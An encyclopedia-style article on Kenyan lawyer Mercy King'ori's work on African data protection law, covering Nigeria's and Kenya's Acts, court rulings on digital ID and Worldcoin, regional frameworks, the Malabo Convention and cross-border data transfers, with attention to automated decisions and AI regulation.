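# Mercy King'ori on data protection and AI regulation in Africa

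## Mercy King'ori's work and the laws it covers

Mercy King'ori is a Kenyan lawyer who studies data protection law in Africa, the rules on what companies and governments may do with information about people. She leads the Africa work of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a US think tank. Since about 2021 she has written about national laws, the African Union's efforts to align them and, increasingly, how regulators can use them to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Data protection law matters for AI because African countries have few other rules for it. According to FPF's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*, around the end of 2025 no African country had a specific law on the development and use of high-risk AI systems. The authorities that dealt with AI did so under data protection law.

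### From Strathmore to FPF

King'ori earned her law degree from Strathmore University in Nairobi in 2019, with a thesis on privacy law in Kenya's internet banking industry, according to her Future of Privacy Forum staff profile. Kenya passed its first Data Protection Act that year. In early research related to her thesis, she assessed Kenyan commercial banks' published data policies against a data protection standard, studied the privacy practices of digital lending apps and wrote a compliance guide for small businesses. At the 2021 TILTing Perspectives technology law conference, she presented preliminary findings on a consent framework for facial recognition among refugees.

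Her FPF profile has no joining date, but she was writing for FPF by May 2022 at the latest, when it published a full report with her as lead author. She may have been writing for it from late 2021, since her earliest known FPF piece, a commentary on a Kenyan court ruling, mentions a Zimbabwean law of December 2021. Her first known title there was policy analyst for Africa, which appears in *Mercy King'Ori*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The University of Copenhagen's *New blog post by Mercy King'ori on the nuances of privacy* (2025) suggests that she still held that title when she visited the university in November 2024. Her later title, policy manager, appears in the FPF profile and in CPDP's *Mercy King'ori*, a conference biography.

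Companies that operate in Africa can join the FPF Africa Council, part of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), for US$5,000 a year. FPF's *The FPF Africa Team*, which names King'ori as the head of FPF Africa, lists the benefits as quarterly calls with regional experts, invitation-only events, a monthly newsletter, direct access to FPF's staff and a chance to influence FPF's activities. FPF also works with governments, and in May 2026 it organized a session with the US State and Commerce Departments at the annual conference of African data protection regulators in Abidjan. There, the head of Nigeria's regulator called for harmonized rules that would support digital trade and cross-border data flows, as Tech and Biz reported in *NDPC Pushes for Harmonised Data Governance Frameworks Across Africa at NADPA Conference*.

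King'ori writes partly for companies that must comply with these laws, and she works for an organization that some of those companies pay. This is a reason to read her policy recommendations with care, especially on moving data between countries, where member companies are likely to prefer fewer restrictions. Her descriptions of the statutes are less of a concern because anyone can check them against the text.

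### One loan application under data protection law

Many Kenyan lenders score applicants from highly personal data, and a loan app may ask for much more than a name and identity number. King'ori noted in her commentary on the court ruling, the Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Kenyan High Court (temporarily) struck down the national digital ID Card*, that one app requested access to the microphone and some requested constant access to the phone's location.

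All of this is personal data, meaning information about a person who is identified or can be identified. Nigeria's 2023 Act has a typical definition, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Nigeria's New Data Protection Act, Explained* reproduces. It covers anyone identifiable "directly or indirectly" through a name, a number, location data or an online identifier. A record of someone's locations is therefore personal data even without a name, if someone could work out whose it is. If the app also matches the shopkeeper's face to her identity card, it handles biometric data. The Nigerian Act classes this data as sensitive, and the lender may use it only if a listed condition is met, such as her consent.

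The lender decides why and how to use the data, which makes it the controller. It may hire a cloud company to store the files and an analytics firm to compute the score. Both are processors because they handle the data on the lender's behalf. Most duties fall on the controller, which must also sign a written agreement with its processors. The roles depend on what each company does with the data. If the analytics firm reuses the shopkeeper's file to train a scoring model that it sells to other lenders, it has chosen its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use.

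The lender needs a lawful ground before it collects any data. Nigeria's Act has six, as does the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. One ground is consent, and another is that a contract with the shopkeeper requires the data. A loan contract plausibly justifies checking her income and past repayments. It is much harder to justify using the microphone on that ground, because data protection laws also limit a controller to data that are necessary for a stated purpose. The lender must tell her who it is, what it will do with the data, who will receive them and how long it will keep them. It must also tell her if a machine will make the decision, and what that could mean for her.

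A controller must complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written study of the risks, before using data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. In Kenya, the deadline is 60 days before the use starts. For the loan app, a DPIA would describe the scoring system and its purpose, and assess whether the lender could achieve that purpose with less data. It would also cover the risks, such as the model wrongly rejecting people who would have repaid, and the safeguards against them. Kenya's High Court enforced the duty in October 2021, when it reversed the launch of a national identity card because the government had not done a DPIA.

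Now the model scores the shopkeeper and rejects her within seconds, without any employee looking at the file. The rule on automated decision-making (ADM) addresses this kind of decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Akana and King'ori note in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* that some African laws contain such a limit, and most of these mimic Article 22.

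For the shopkeeper applying for a loan, the rule is closer to a right of review than to a ban. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent, and a lender can often claim the contract or the consent. The shopkeeper then still has the right to have a human being step in, to give her own view and to contest the result. The rule also covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so a lender that has a clerk click "approve" on every refusal can argue that a person made the decision. A regulator must then ask whether the clerk had the time and the authority to disagree.

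The shopkeeper can complain to the data protection authority (DPA), the public body that enforces the law, if she thinks the lender broke it. The *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* gives the regulator the usual powers to investigate, issue compliance and enforcement orders, and impose penalties. It also provides for judicial review and civil remedies. In Kenya, a person in the shopkeeper's position must normally go to the regulator before going to court.

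How useful these powers are depends on the regulator. For *A Look into DPA Strategies in the African Continent* (2022), King'ori and Dorwart reviewed the strategy papers and annual reports of seven African data protection authorities. In one case much like the shopkeeper's, Nigeria's regulator had fined a digital lender 10 million naira. But most authorities were spending their time on paperwork such as approving data transfers and registering controllers. Cape Verde's had issued 1,307 authorizations since 2015 and had published no fines. Tunisia's was an exception, issuing 117 fines in 2020 alone. Funding explains part of the difference. Kenya's regulator had ten staff in 2021 and expected to fall 76% short of the resources it needed. Egypt still had no authority two years after passing its law. Regulators wrote most of these documents about themselves, so the documents are better evidence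 of budgets and plans than of how well regulators handle complaints.

### European models

Most of the terms in the loan example are European. Cape Verde passed Africa's first data protection law in 2001, six years after the European Union adopted Directive 95/46/EC, which required EU members to regulate the use of personal data. The directive also restricted data transfers to countries outside the EU that lacked "adequate" protection, so a similar law became commercially useful to countries that wanted to sell services to European companies.

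Mauritius is the clearest case. It modeled its 2004 law on the directive and amended it twice to match the directive more closely, hoping the EU would formally find its protections adequate and that this would attract European outsourcing work. It replaced the law in 2017 and still plans to seek an adequacy decision. The directive also reached Africa through regional blocs. King'ori (2024), in *RECs*, examined four regional frameworks dating from 2008 to 2013 and found that their drafters had borrowed heavily from the directive. Part of that drafting took place in an EU-funded harmonization project.

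The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and became the new model for African laws. Nigeria's definition of personal data closely follows Article 4(1) of the GDPR. Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026) says this copying is why African states have tended since 2016 to put individual rights ahead of innovation with data.

Countries copied European law at different times, so some of their laws follow the 1995 directive and others follow the GDPR. The directive had a rule on automated decisions, but the DPIA requirement came in with the GDPR. Seychelles passed a law without that requirement in 2002, never put it into effect, and included the requirement in a new law in 2023. Botswana's 2018 law also lacked it until a new Act added it in 2024. Some African countries still have laws modelled on the directive, under which a lender may be able to launch a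 scoring system without any written study of its risks.

Scholars disagree about whether African states could have done otherwise. *Data Protection Legal Reforms in Africa*, a University of Passau thesis comparing Senegal and Tanzania, argues that African states have very little chance of resisting Western frameworks on cultural grounds. Its author still warns that Africa could become "a puppet of foreign data protection regulation" if it takes no part in making the global rules. King'ori puts more weight on local norms, and argued in her Copenhagen research that observers have often misread African ideas of privacy through Western ones and that global concepts of privacy need grounding in local realities. King'ori, Quee and Dorwart reported in *The African Union's Data Policy Framework* that the African Union similarly wants its members to stop being "standard takers" and become "standard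 makers".

The borrowing is easy to prove by comparing the articles side by side. It is harder to establish whether the borrowed rules fit badly, because that depends on how people and regulators use them, and in 2022 most African authorities had decided few cases. The best evidence of a poor fit is that small firms in some countries have struggled to comply. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, partly in response to AI, so governments that copied it must now decide whether to make similar changes.

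The number of African countries with a data protection law has kept growing. King'ori and Dorwart counted 33 in May 2022. The latest scholarly count, in *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* (2025), is 36 of the African Union's 55 member states as of January 2024, with drafts pending in Ethiopia, Malawi and Namibia. Ethiopia and Malawi have since passed theirs, which makes at least 38. A company report on IT-Online gives 39 for 2024, but it may define such laws more loosely.

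### Publications, 2021–2026

King'ori's work for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) relies mainly on close reading of one country's law, comparison of regional and continental texts, and surveys of what legislators and regulators are doing. FPF's list of Africa posts also names her as the author of *Looking Back to Forge Ahead*, an essay on the idea of an "African conception" of privacy. *Cross-Border Data Flows in Africa* (King'ori, 2025) examines the rules for sending data from one African country to another, and draws on feedback from an event that FPF held at the regulators' 2025 conference in Abuja.

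| Date | Publication | Co-authors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between December 2021 and May 2022 | *How the Kenyan High Court (temporarily) struck down the national digital ID Card* | None named | One court ruling, read against Kenya's Act |
| May 2022 | *A Look into DPA Strategies* | Hunter Dorwart | Plans and annual reports of seven regulators |
| 2022 or early 2023 | *Looking Back to Forge Ahead* | None named | History and social norms |
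| By March 2023 | *The African Union's Data Policy Framework* | Ulric Quee, Hunter Dorwart | One continental policy text |
| February 2024 | *RECs* | None | Four regional frameworks, compared with the African Union's data protection treaty |
| After July 2024 | *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* | Chuma Akana | One continental strategy, compared with national ones |
| June 2025 | *Cross-Border Data Flows in Africa* | None | Laws and policies on data transfers |
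| Around the end of 2025 | *Africa's Data Protection Reforms* | None named | Survey of reforms in seven countries |

Two of these pieces, the court commentary and the survey of reforms, have no byline on the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) site. King'ori's staff profile lists both, and a database on statelessness credits the commentary to her. It is less certain that she alone wrote the survey. She discussed it in a recorded conversation with Ridwan Oloyede of the consultancy Tech Hive Advisory, but the FPF page with the recording, *Data Protection Reforms in Africa*, presents the survey as the organization's own analysis. FPF's explainer on the Nigerian Act has no confirmed author, so its findings are best credited to FPF. King'ori also contributed to a report on AI regulation in Africa by Tsebee and Oloyede.

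## Her analysis of Nigerian and Kenyan law

Nigeria's Data Protection Act became law on June 12, 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer goes through the Act part by part and compares it with the GDPR and Nigeria's earlier rules. It covers automated decisions but little else about AI, so readers have to work out most of the consequences for AI companies from the Act itself.

### What Nigeria's Act requires

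The Act creates a class of controllers and processors "of major importance". A company belongs to the class if it is based or operates in Nigeria and handles the data of more people than a number set by the regulator, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission. The Commission can also designate companies whose data matter to the economy, society or national security. Members of the class must register within six months, and controllers among them must appoint a data protection officer. FPF compares the class to the European Union's category of very large online platforms and suggests that the Commission could attach further duties to it. Those could presumably include duties for AI developers, though FPF does not say so. The comparison now looks strained, because a Commission guidance notice of February 2024 set the threshold at 200 people in six months, which almost any AI product with Nigerian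 users would exceed.

Every controller and processor, large or small, also owes a "duty of care" under section 24. FPF links this to accountability, meaning that a company must be able to show that it follows the Act's principles. A duty of care is also the basis of negligence claims, and section 51 lets people sue for damages. A court could therefore hold an analytics firm liable to loan applicants it scores carelessly, even if the firm's only contract is with the lender. FPF does not make this point. It is an inference from the Act, which does not define what would breach the duty.

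The Act applies to a foreign company if it processes the data of someone in Nigeria. FPF notes that the GDPR is narrower because its reach depends on whether a foreign company targets people in the European Union. This difference matters for AI, although FPF does not make that connection. A developer abroad that collects web pages to train a model will almost certainly pick up data about Nigerians, and section 2 has no exception for a developer with no Nigerian customers.

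Section 28 of Nigeria's Act requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for high-risk processing. If the DPIA shows that the risk would stay high despite the planned safeguards, the company must consult the Commission before it starts processing. FPF points out that the Act, unlike Kenya's, doesn't specify how far in advance. The Act also has no list of high-risk uses, although the Commission can issue one, so an AI company must first decide for itself whether it needs a DPIA.

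The duty to do a DPIA falls on the controller alone. A bank that buys a scoring model must assess it, even though the vendor knows far more about how the model works. If the vendor runs the model on the bank's behalf, the vendor is a processor, and section 29 requires the bank to make sure the vendor provides the information the bank needs. If the vendor only sells the software and never handles applicants' data, the Act gives the bank no similar way to get that information. FPF does not discuss this case, which is common in AI.

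Police and security agencies do not have to do DPIAs when they process data to investigate crime or protect national security, so a police force could introduce facial recognition without one. But the exemption in section 3 covers only Part V of the Act. The rule on automated decisions is in Part VI, so on a plain reading it still binds the police.

The ADM rule, section 37, closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR and has much the same three exceptions, for contracts, legal authorization and consent. Under all three, the person keeps the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision, whereas Article 22 attaches these safeguards only to the contract and consent exceptions. FPF found that the 2022 bill had withheld them where a law authorized the automated decision, but the final Act restored them. If a Nigerian agency used an algorithm to allocate welfare payments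 under a statute, applicants could ask for a person to review their case.

The Nigerian Act requires less explanation of automated decisions than the GDPR does, a difference that FPF does not mention. The GDPR requires controllers to give people meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. Sections 27 and 34 of the Nigerian Act require a lender to disclose the automated decision-making and its consequences but not the logic, so a rejected borrower can contest a score without learning how the model produced it.

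### Penalties and gaps

Section 48 allows a penalty for a controller of major importance of "up to" the higher of 10 million naira and 2% of the previous year's gross revenue. FPF describes this maximum as if it were a fixed penalty. The percentage sets the maximum when revenue exceeds 500 million naira. For other controllers, the fixed figure is 2 million naira and the revenue threshold is 100 million.

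| Annual gross revenue (naira) | Maximum penalty, major importance | Maximum penalty, other controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 10 million | 2 million |
| 300 million | 10 million | 6 million |
| 500 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| 10 billion | 200 million | 200 million |

The two ceilings on fines are the same for companies with annual revenue above 500 million naira. The higher penalties for companies of major importance, which FPF highlights, therefore affect only small and medium-sized ones.

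FPF also found that the Act has no procedure for people who want to exercise their rights, such as a deadline for a company to answer someone's request for a copy of their data, and no time limit for resolving complaints. FPF thought it unclear what would trigger an enforcement order or a penalty, but the gazetted text is clearer than FPF suggests. The Commission can impose a penalty once it has completed an investigation and is satisfied that a company broke the Act. It must weigh seven factors, including the gravity of the breach, the number of people involved and whether the company acted intentionally. The Act is less clear about when the Commission should go straight to a penalty and when it should first issue a compliance order, which only requires the company to put things right.

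Some smaller details in the explainer do not match the gazetted Act either. FPF says members of the Commission's governing council serve five-year terms, but the Act sets four-year terms. It also cites section 28 for the licensing of private auditors, which is in section 33. FPF may have worked from an earlier version of the text.

### Nigeria since 2023

The Commission has since filled part of the procedural gap. Its General Application and Implementation Directive, in effect since September 2025, includes a standard notice that people can use to raise a grievance with a controller. The directive also replaced the 2019 regulation that had remained in force alongside the Act.

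Members of Nigeria's parliament have proposed bigger changes, and the Future of Privacy Forum's survey of African reforms describes two bills. The first, from 2024, would require social media companies to open offices in Nigeria. Its sponsor, Senator Ned Nwoko, argued that a local presence would help the economy and make the companies comply with Nigerian law. Civil society groups objected that the requirement goes beyond the purpose of a data protection law. FPF agreed that the Act regulates the use of data in all sectors and does not single out types of company, and it described the bill as part of a history of state control over online speech that includes outright bans. There is still a practical case for the bill, because the Commission has little power over foreign companies with no staff or assets in Nigeria, even though the Act covers them.

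The second bill, from 2025, matters more for AI. It would require app developers to register with the Commission, build consent interfaces and carry out a DPIA every year. Because it applies to developers, it might cover a vendor that sells scoring software without handling any applicant's data. The annual requirement would also replace the company's own judgment about risk, which could produce many DPIAs of little value. Around the end of 2025, FPF found few updates on either bill, and neither had changed the Act.

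Enforcement has changed more than the text of the law. In July 2025 the Commission fined the pay-television company MultiChoice 766 million naira, or about $500,000, for unlawful data transfers and intrusive processing that affected subscribers and other people, according to TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor to regulate AI*. The fine is about 77 times the fixed limit of 10 million naira. If the Commission kept to the section 48 ceiling, MultiChoice's revenue must have been at least 38.3 billion naira. The percentage of revenue is now the limit that matters, because the naira has lost so much value. Ten million naira was worth about $22,000 when FPF wrote its explainer and about $6,500 at the exchange rate TechCabal used.

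### The Kenyan digital ID ruling

King'ori's commentary for the Future of Privacy Forum on Kenya's digital ID card examines the government's failure to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Kenya created a national identity system by amending its registration law in 2018, and officials began collecting biometric data nationwide in March 2019, eight months before the Data Protection Act took effect. In January 2020 the High Court allowed the system to proceed only once the government had put adequate rules in place. It also held that collecting people's DNA and GPS coordinates was intrusive and unnecessary. That November the government launched the Huduma Card. The Katiba Institute, which litigates on constitutional questions, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai went to court because the government had not carried out a DPIA.

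The government argued that the Act did not cover the system's data. Justice Jairus Ngaah disagreed in October 2021. He reasoned that Parliament had passed the Act to give effect to a constitutional right to privacy that already bound the state, so the DPIA requirement imposed no new burden and could apply to data collected before the Act. He quashed the launch and ordered the government to do a DPIA before going further.

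In *Republic v Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021), the High Court of Kenya quashed the decision to launch the card because it breached section 31 of the Data Protection Act, but refused a request to prohibit the card altogether. King'ori opens her commentary by saying that the court declared the card unconstitutional, which is broader than what it decided. Her analysis fits the narrower ruling, since she expected the rollout to resume after the data protection impact assessment.

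She argued that, by the court's reasoning on older data, other information systems built after Kenya adopted its constitution in 2010 might also need DPIAs if they pose a high risk. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not safely assume that Kenyan data collected before November 2019 fall outside the Act, although King'ori did not discuss training data. She also noted that the court never explained what makes processing "high risk". Kenya's general regulations list high-risk uses but exclude civil registration bodies, and the separate regulations for those bodies only refer back to the Act.

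The ruling oddly gives an advocacy group a quicker route to a judge than the person whose data the government used. The court held that Ghai, whose data were at stake, should have complained to the Data Commissioner first or asked the court for an exemption. The Katiba Institute could sue directly because an organization has no personal data of its own and so cannot use the complaints procedure. King'ori left open when an individual may bypass the regulator, given that the constitution lets people go to court over violations of their rights.

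Before the ruling, the government had already spent 10 billion shillings and issued more than 10 million cards, according to officials quoted in September 2021 in Biometric Update's *Kenya’s digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*. The Court of Appeal later refused to suspend the orders, partly because the government was already complying with them, according to The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*. King'ori reported that the ministry had completed a DPIA but had not published it.

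The government then repeated the mistake, and the High Court halted the card's successor, Maisha Namba, over a missing DPIA (Biometric Update, *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*). A second suspension followed in July 2024. A judge lifted it within three weeks because a long halt to issuing IDs would harm the public, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya’s digital ID delivery back on*. The 2021 ruling made the DPIA duty enforceable in court, but it evidently did not lead the government to do DPIAs first routinely.

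### Worldcoin

Kenya's next big data protection dispute involved a private company's cryptocurrency project, Worldcoin. It scanned people's irises with a device called the Orb and gave them a digital ID and tokens worth about 7,000 shillings ($54) in return (Mureithi 2024, *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities*). Worldcoin began collecting data in Kenya during tests in 2021 and launched there in July 2023, but the government soon suspended it. The National Assembly set up a committee of inquiry on August 15, which reported on September 28, according to *Case Commentary on Worldcoin in Kenya* by CIPIT, a research center at Strathmore University. Committee members wanted to know how a company not registered in Kenya had obtained a certificate from the Data Commissioner (Parliament of Kenya, *Ad Hoc Committee of Inquiry Questions Data Commissioner Over Registration*).

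In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US)* (2025), Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya found that the companies had not done an adequate DPIA and had continued to process data after the Commissioner told them in June 2022 to restrict it. She also found that people had not consented freely, because the companies had offered tokens in return and had not explained the risks properly. She ordered the companies to delete the biometric data within seven days under the Commissioner's supervision. The Katiba Institute, one of the groups that brought the case, has since said that the data was deleted.

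The judgment matters to AI developers, who often pay people for recordings of their voices or images of their faces. A developer that pays poor people for biometric data in Kenya should expect a court to ask whether those people could realistically refuse. Payment was only one of the reasons for the ruling, along with vague disclosures and agents who accepted the terms on users' behalf.

### Reform of Kenya's Act and the AI Bill

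King'ori is mainly interested in how the Worldcoin inquiry affected the law. The committee's findings were not binding, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF) survey, they led to several proposed amendments. Before registering with the Commissioner, foreign companies would have to prove that they had registered as companies in Kenya. Companies would have to disclose fully how they use and store data from Kenya. The Commissioner would gain more discretion over fines and would report to a new board. FPF observes that no one has explained what the extra discretion would involve. The board could improve oversight, but it could also weaken the office's independence, depending on who appoints its members.

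The Data Protection and Governance Society of Kenya has asked for a tribunal to hear the many appeals against the Commissioner's decisions that now go to the High Court. It also wants the Commissioner's power to exempt organizations from parts of the Act repealed. TechCabal reports that proposals from March 2025 would strengthen people's right to object to decisions made solely by AI or other automated systems. FPF described the negotiations as still under way around the end of 2025, with a public consultation to come.

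Kenya has also started to deal with AI separately. The government published a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 in March 2025, but a strategy does not bind companies. Senator Karen Nyamu introduced an Artificial Intelligence Bill in the Senate on February 19, 2026. In the TechCabal article reporting this, King'ori does not comment on the Bill itself. She says policymakers increasingly realize that data protection laws do not cover every aspect of digital governance, which is an argument for some separate rules.

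### Digital lenders

In an early article, *The Data Protection Act as a tool for permitting innovation*, King'ori disputed the common view that law and innovation clash in Kenya's digital finance market. Her FPF profile lists a study of how lenders behaved under the Act, CIPIT's *Privacy & Data Protection Practices of Digital Lending Apps in Kenya* (2021), among her publications and contributions. Its credited authors are Grace Mutung'u and Kevin Muchwat, so her part in it is unclear.

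The researchers read the privacy policies of seven popular apps and listed the permissions each app requested. They also ran the apps on a phone and recorded which servers each one contacted when it started. Tala, for example, connected to three companies that analyze users' behavior or help to target advertising. None of the seven had published a DPIA, and none explicitly offered redress to borrowers who objected to an automated decision. All the privacy policies were only in English. CIPIT concluded that the apps did not comply with the Act, which was then only about a year old, but some of this evidence is indirect. The test showed where the apps sent data but not whether anyone sold it, and a lender may have done a DPIA without publishing it.

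Kenya then brought digital lenders under central bank rules in 2021 and 2022, and its data protection regulator, the ODPC, published the *Guidance Note for Digital Credit Providers* (2024). FPF's survey mentions numerous enforcement decisions against lenders, some of them repeat offenders. Yet in December 2024 apps were still demanding access to contacts, call logs and text messages, and lenders were using this information to shame borrowers who had fallen behind, according to Global Voices' *Kenyan money lending apps invade borrowers’ privacy to recover debts* (2024).

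Weak penalties may be one reason. Kenya's maximum administrative fine is 5 million shillings (about $35,000) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, according to *Fintech 2026* (Ndolo, Wagacha and colleagues, 2026). A Kenyan lender with a turnover of 10 billion shillings can therefore be fined at most 0.05% of its turnover, while a Nigerian company with revenue of 10 billion naira can be fined up to 2%. King'ori stresses a different problem, telling TechCabal that "what has really been challenged is capacity among regulators".

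Both explanations are plausible, and the statute alone doesn't show which matters more. Kenya's Act requires a lender to assess a risky scoring system, lets a borrower challenge an automated refusal and sets small fines. Researchers would have to test the apps or see the data protection impact assessments to find out whether lenders comply. They would also need to know how many rejected applicants ask for a human review, and how often the lender then changes its mind, to tell whether borrowers benefit.

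## Aligning data protection rules across the continent

The African Union (AU) wants a single digital market in which personal data can move easily between its 55 member states. For now, a company operating in several of them must follow each country's data protection law, and these laws set different conditions for sending data abroad. The AU relies on the regional economic communities (RECs), eight blocs such as ECOWAS in West Africa, to bring the laws closer together.

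### Four regional frameworks

Four of the eight blocs adopted data protection frameworks, which King'ori compared in her 2024 report. Three of these frameworks restrict data transfers to countries without "adequate" protection, as the 1995 European directive did.

| Bloc | Framework | Binding | Rule on transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| East African Community (EAC) | Cyberlaw framework, discussed in 2008 and adopted in 2010 | No | None |
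| Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) | Supplementary Act, 2010 | Yes | Countries outside the bloc need adequate protection, with some exceptions, and the controller must notify the regulator |
| Southern African Development Community (SADC) | Model law, 2012 | No | Restrictions cover countries outside the bloc and members that have not adopted the model law |
| Economic Community of Central African States (ECCAS) | Model law, 2013 | No | Countries outside the bloc need adequate protection, or the controller must offer sufficient guarantees |

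The SADC rule is odd for a bloc that promotes integration. Adopting the model law is voluntary, but a member that adopts it must restrict data transfers to neighbors that have not.

Only the ECOWAS act binds governments, and the bloc's Court of Justice can in theory enforce it against them. Yet King'ori concluded in her 2025 brief on data transfers that the regional frameworks have had minimal impact on the content of national laws. For ECOWAS, she points to the bloc's general difficulty in enforcing its acts and to members that passed their own laws and kept authority over them. ECOWAS also did not update the act as technology and other countries' laws changed. She mentions no case of anyone taking a government to the court over the act.

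The act also seems to have had only a weak effect on how many countries passed laws. By February 2024, 11 of the 15 countries then in ECOWAS (73%) had a data protection law. If the continental total was 36, about 25 of the other 40 AU members (63%) had one. It can't account for all of the West African laws, since Cape Verde passed its law nine years before the act.

The influence of the voluntary frameworks is harder to judge. Kenya and Uganda had begun their reforms before the EAC adopted its framework, while South Africa looked to the SADC model law when it wrote its own rules. Comparing the texts cannot settle the question, because the regional frameworks and many national laws borrowed from the same European directive, and a clause they share may have come directly from it. Researchers would need drafting records or interviews with the drafters to trace the clause's origin.

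ECOWAS is revising its act, SADC plans to revise its model law, and the EAC is developing a data governance framework. King'ori argues that new regional rules should be legally binding. The ECOWAS experience suggests that binding rules will not be enough unless someone enforces them.

### The Malabo Convention

African Union (AU) members adopted the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention, in Malabo in June 2014. It obliges the states that ratify it to pass data protection laws and create independent regulators. It took effect in June 2023, after 15 states had ratified it.

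King'ori identifies several gaps in the treaty. It does not define profiling or biometric data, although more and more African countries have digital ID systems that rely on biometric data. Mauritius and Zambia took their definition of biometric data from the GDPR, while Ghana's Act has none. The treaty restricts transfers to countries outside the AU but has no rule for transfers between AU members, some of which have no data protection law. King'ori concedes that restrictions within Africa might have hampered attempts to develop common practices. Salami (2022), in *Implementing the AfCFTA Agreement*, adds that the treaty does not cover controllers located outside the AU.

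Enforcement is a bigger problem than the missing definitions, which states can borrow from elsewhere. No continental body enforces the treaty, and each state decides who sits on its regulator and how large the penalties are. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights could in theory hear privacy cases, but only against states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and they can withdraw. A government that ignores a ruling faces few consequences. It is also unclear which text prevails if the treaty conflicts with a regional one such as the ECOWAS act.

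Kandolo (2025), in *La ratification par la RDC de la Convention de Malabo*, defends the Malabo Convention as a framework meant to push states to legislate, not to give people rights they could claim directly. Ratification can still have domestic effects in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where treaties rank above ordinary statutes. A ministerial order of August 2024 gave the data protection authority's powers to the telecoms regulator, and Kandolo questions whether this meets the treaty's requirement of an independent authority. Critics of the order can now cite the treaty against it. The deference to states that King'ori describes therefore has limits, at least where national courts are willing to enforce treaties.

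Sources differ on how many states have ratified the Malabo Convention. The African Union (2024) listed 16 in July 2024, and Congo deposited its ratification in June 2025, which makes at least 17. Kandolo counts Congo as the 19th, which would fit if Benin and Madagascar had joined by then. Youth Democracy Cohort, which argues for ratification, gives 20 for 2026. *Benin Ratifies Malabo Convention on Cybersecurity* (Quenum, 2024) reports that Benin's parliament approved ratification in January 2024, and *Madagascar Joins the Malabo Convention on Cyber Security* (We Are Tech Africa) reports that Madagascar's digital ministry announced the country's accession. But after a parliament approves ratification, the government must still deposit it with the AU, which took Congo more than two years after its National Assembly's approval.

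Kenya has been slow too. Its Cabinet had approved accession by September 2025, according to Otieno's *Accession to the Malabo Convention and the Future of Data Governance* (2025). The data protection regulator, the ODPC, announced a call for written public submissions in *Kenya Undertakes Stakeholder Consultations on Accession to the Malabo Convention*. Yet the treaty is not among the 76 entries in the National Assembly's *Sessional Papers/Treaties/Protocols Tracker 2026*, which runs to August 20, 2026. The tracker does list the Budapest Convention, a rival treaty on cybercrime, which reached the Assembly in July.

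The treaty's breadth may be one reason for its slow uptake. It covers electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity together, while African countries have generally passed separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection, as Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) points out. Governments may also be waiting for a new text. In June 2022 the AU was seeking consultants to review the treaty, but the Future of Privacy Forum's survey of reforms still mentions only announced plans to revise it.

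### Data sovereignty and localization

In July 2022 the AU also released its Data Policy Framework, a guidance document for governments rather than a treaty. King'ori and colleagues consider it significant that the framework separates data sovereignty from data localization. Sovereignty is a state's right to make rules about data in line with its own interests. Localization, a requirement to keep certain data inside the country, is one way of using that right. The framework supports sovereignty but generally cautions against localization. Under the framework, a government that still wants localization should weigh the possible harm to human rights, name the specific kinds of data covered, and not use data security as a pretext for protectionism.

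King'ori took a similar view of sovereignty in March 2026, telling TechCabal that "it's not about saying data doesn't go anywhere". She said the task is to identify which data should stay within a country's borders for legal reasons.

Some national laws already work this way. Kenya's technology minister can order local processing of certain data to protect the state's strategic interests or revenue, and Nigeria's regulator can name categories of data that may not leave the country. In Rwanda, by contrast, companies must store personal data in the country unless they hold a certificate that authorizes storage abroad. Ghana's 2025 bill would also make storing data locally the default, except where doing so would impair a business's operations.

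The African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) could give the AU's advice legal force. AU leaders adopted the AfCFTA's Protocol on Digital Trade in February 2024. Article 20 generally allows data to flow between countries, and an annex covers transfers in detail. According to TechCabal, states must align their laws with the protocol within five years of ratifying it. But in September 2026 the AfCFTA was still seeking the first ratifications of its key protocols and counting on Ghana and Kenya for help, according to Africa Intelligence's *AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase* (2026). If the digital trade protocol is one of them, the five-year period had not started for any country by then.

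### Transfer tools

In the meantime, companies depend on the transfer tools in national laws. King'ori's brief finds that most African countries' laws include familiar tools but that few of them work well in practice.

The most common legal basis for sending personal data abroad is adequacy. A regulator assesses the destination country's law and, if it is good enough, companies can in principle send data there without further safeguards. Regulators in Botswana and Nigeria have made such assessments, but there are no common African guidelines for them. King'ori reports that Nigeria's High Court annulled the country's list of approved destinations because the assessment had not followed the law, although according to the headline she cites, the court struck down only part of the list. In Mauritius, the regulator may demand proof of safeguards even for transfers to an adequate country. Kenya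 is in talks with the European Commission about an adequacy decision for Kenya.

If the destination is not adequate, a company can commit by contract to protect the data. Standard contractual clauses are terms a regulator has approved in advance, so the parties do not have to write their own and hope they suffice. As of June 2025, only Rwanda had issued a set, in February 2024. Elsewhere, companies draft their own agreements. Many laws also mention binding corporate rules, which a corporate group adopts for transfers between its own companies.

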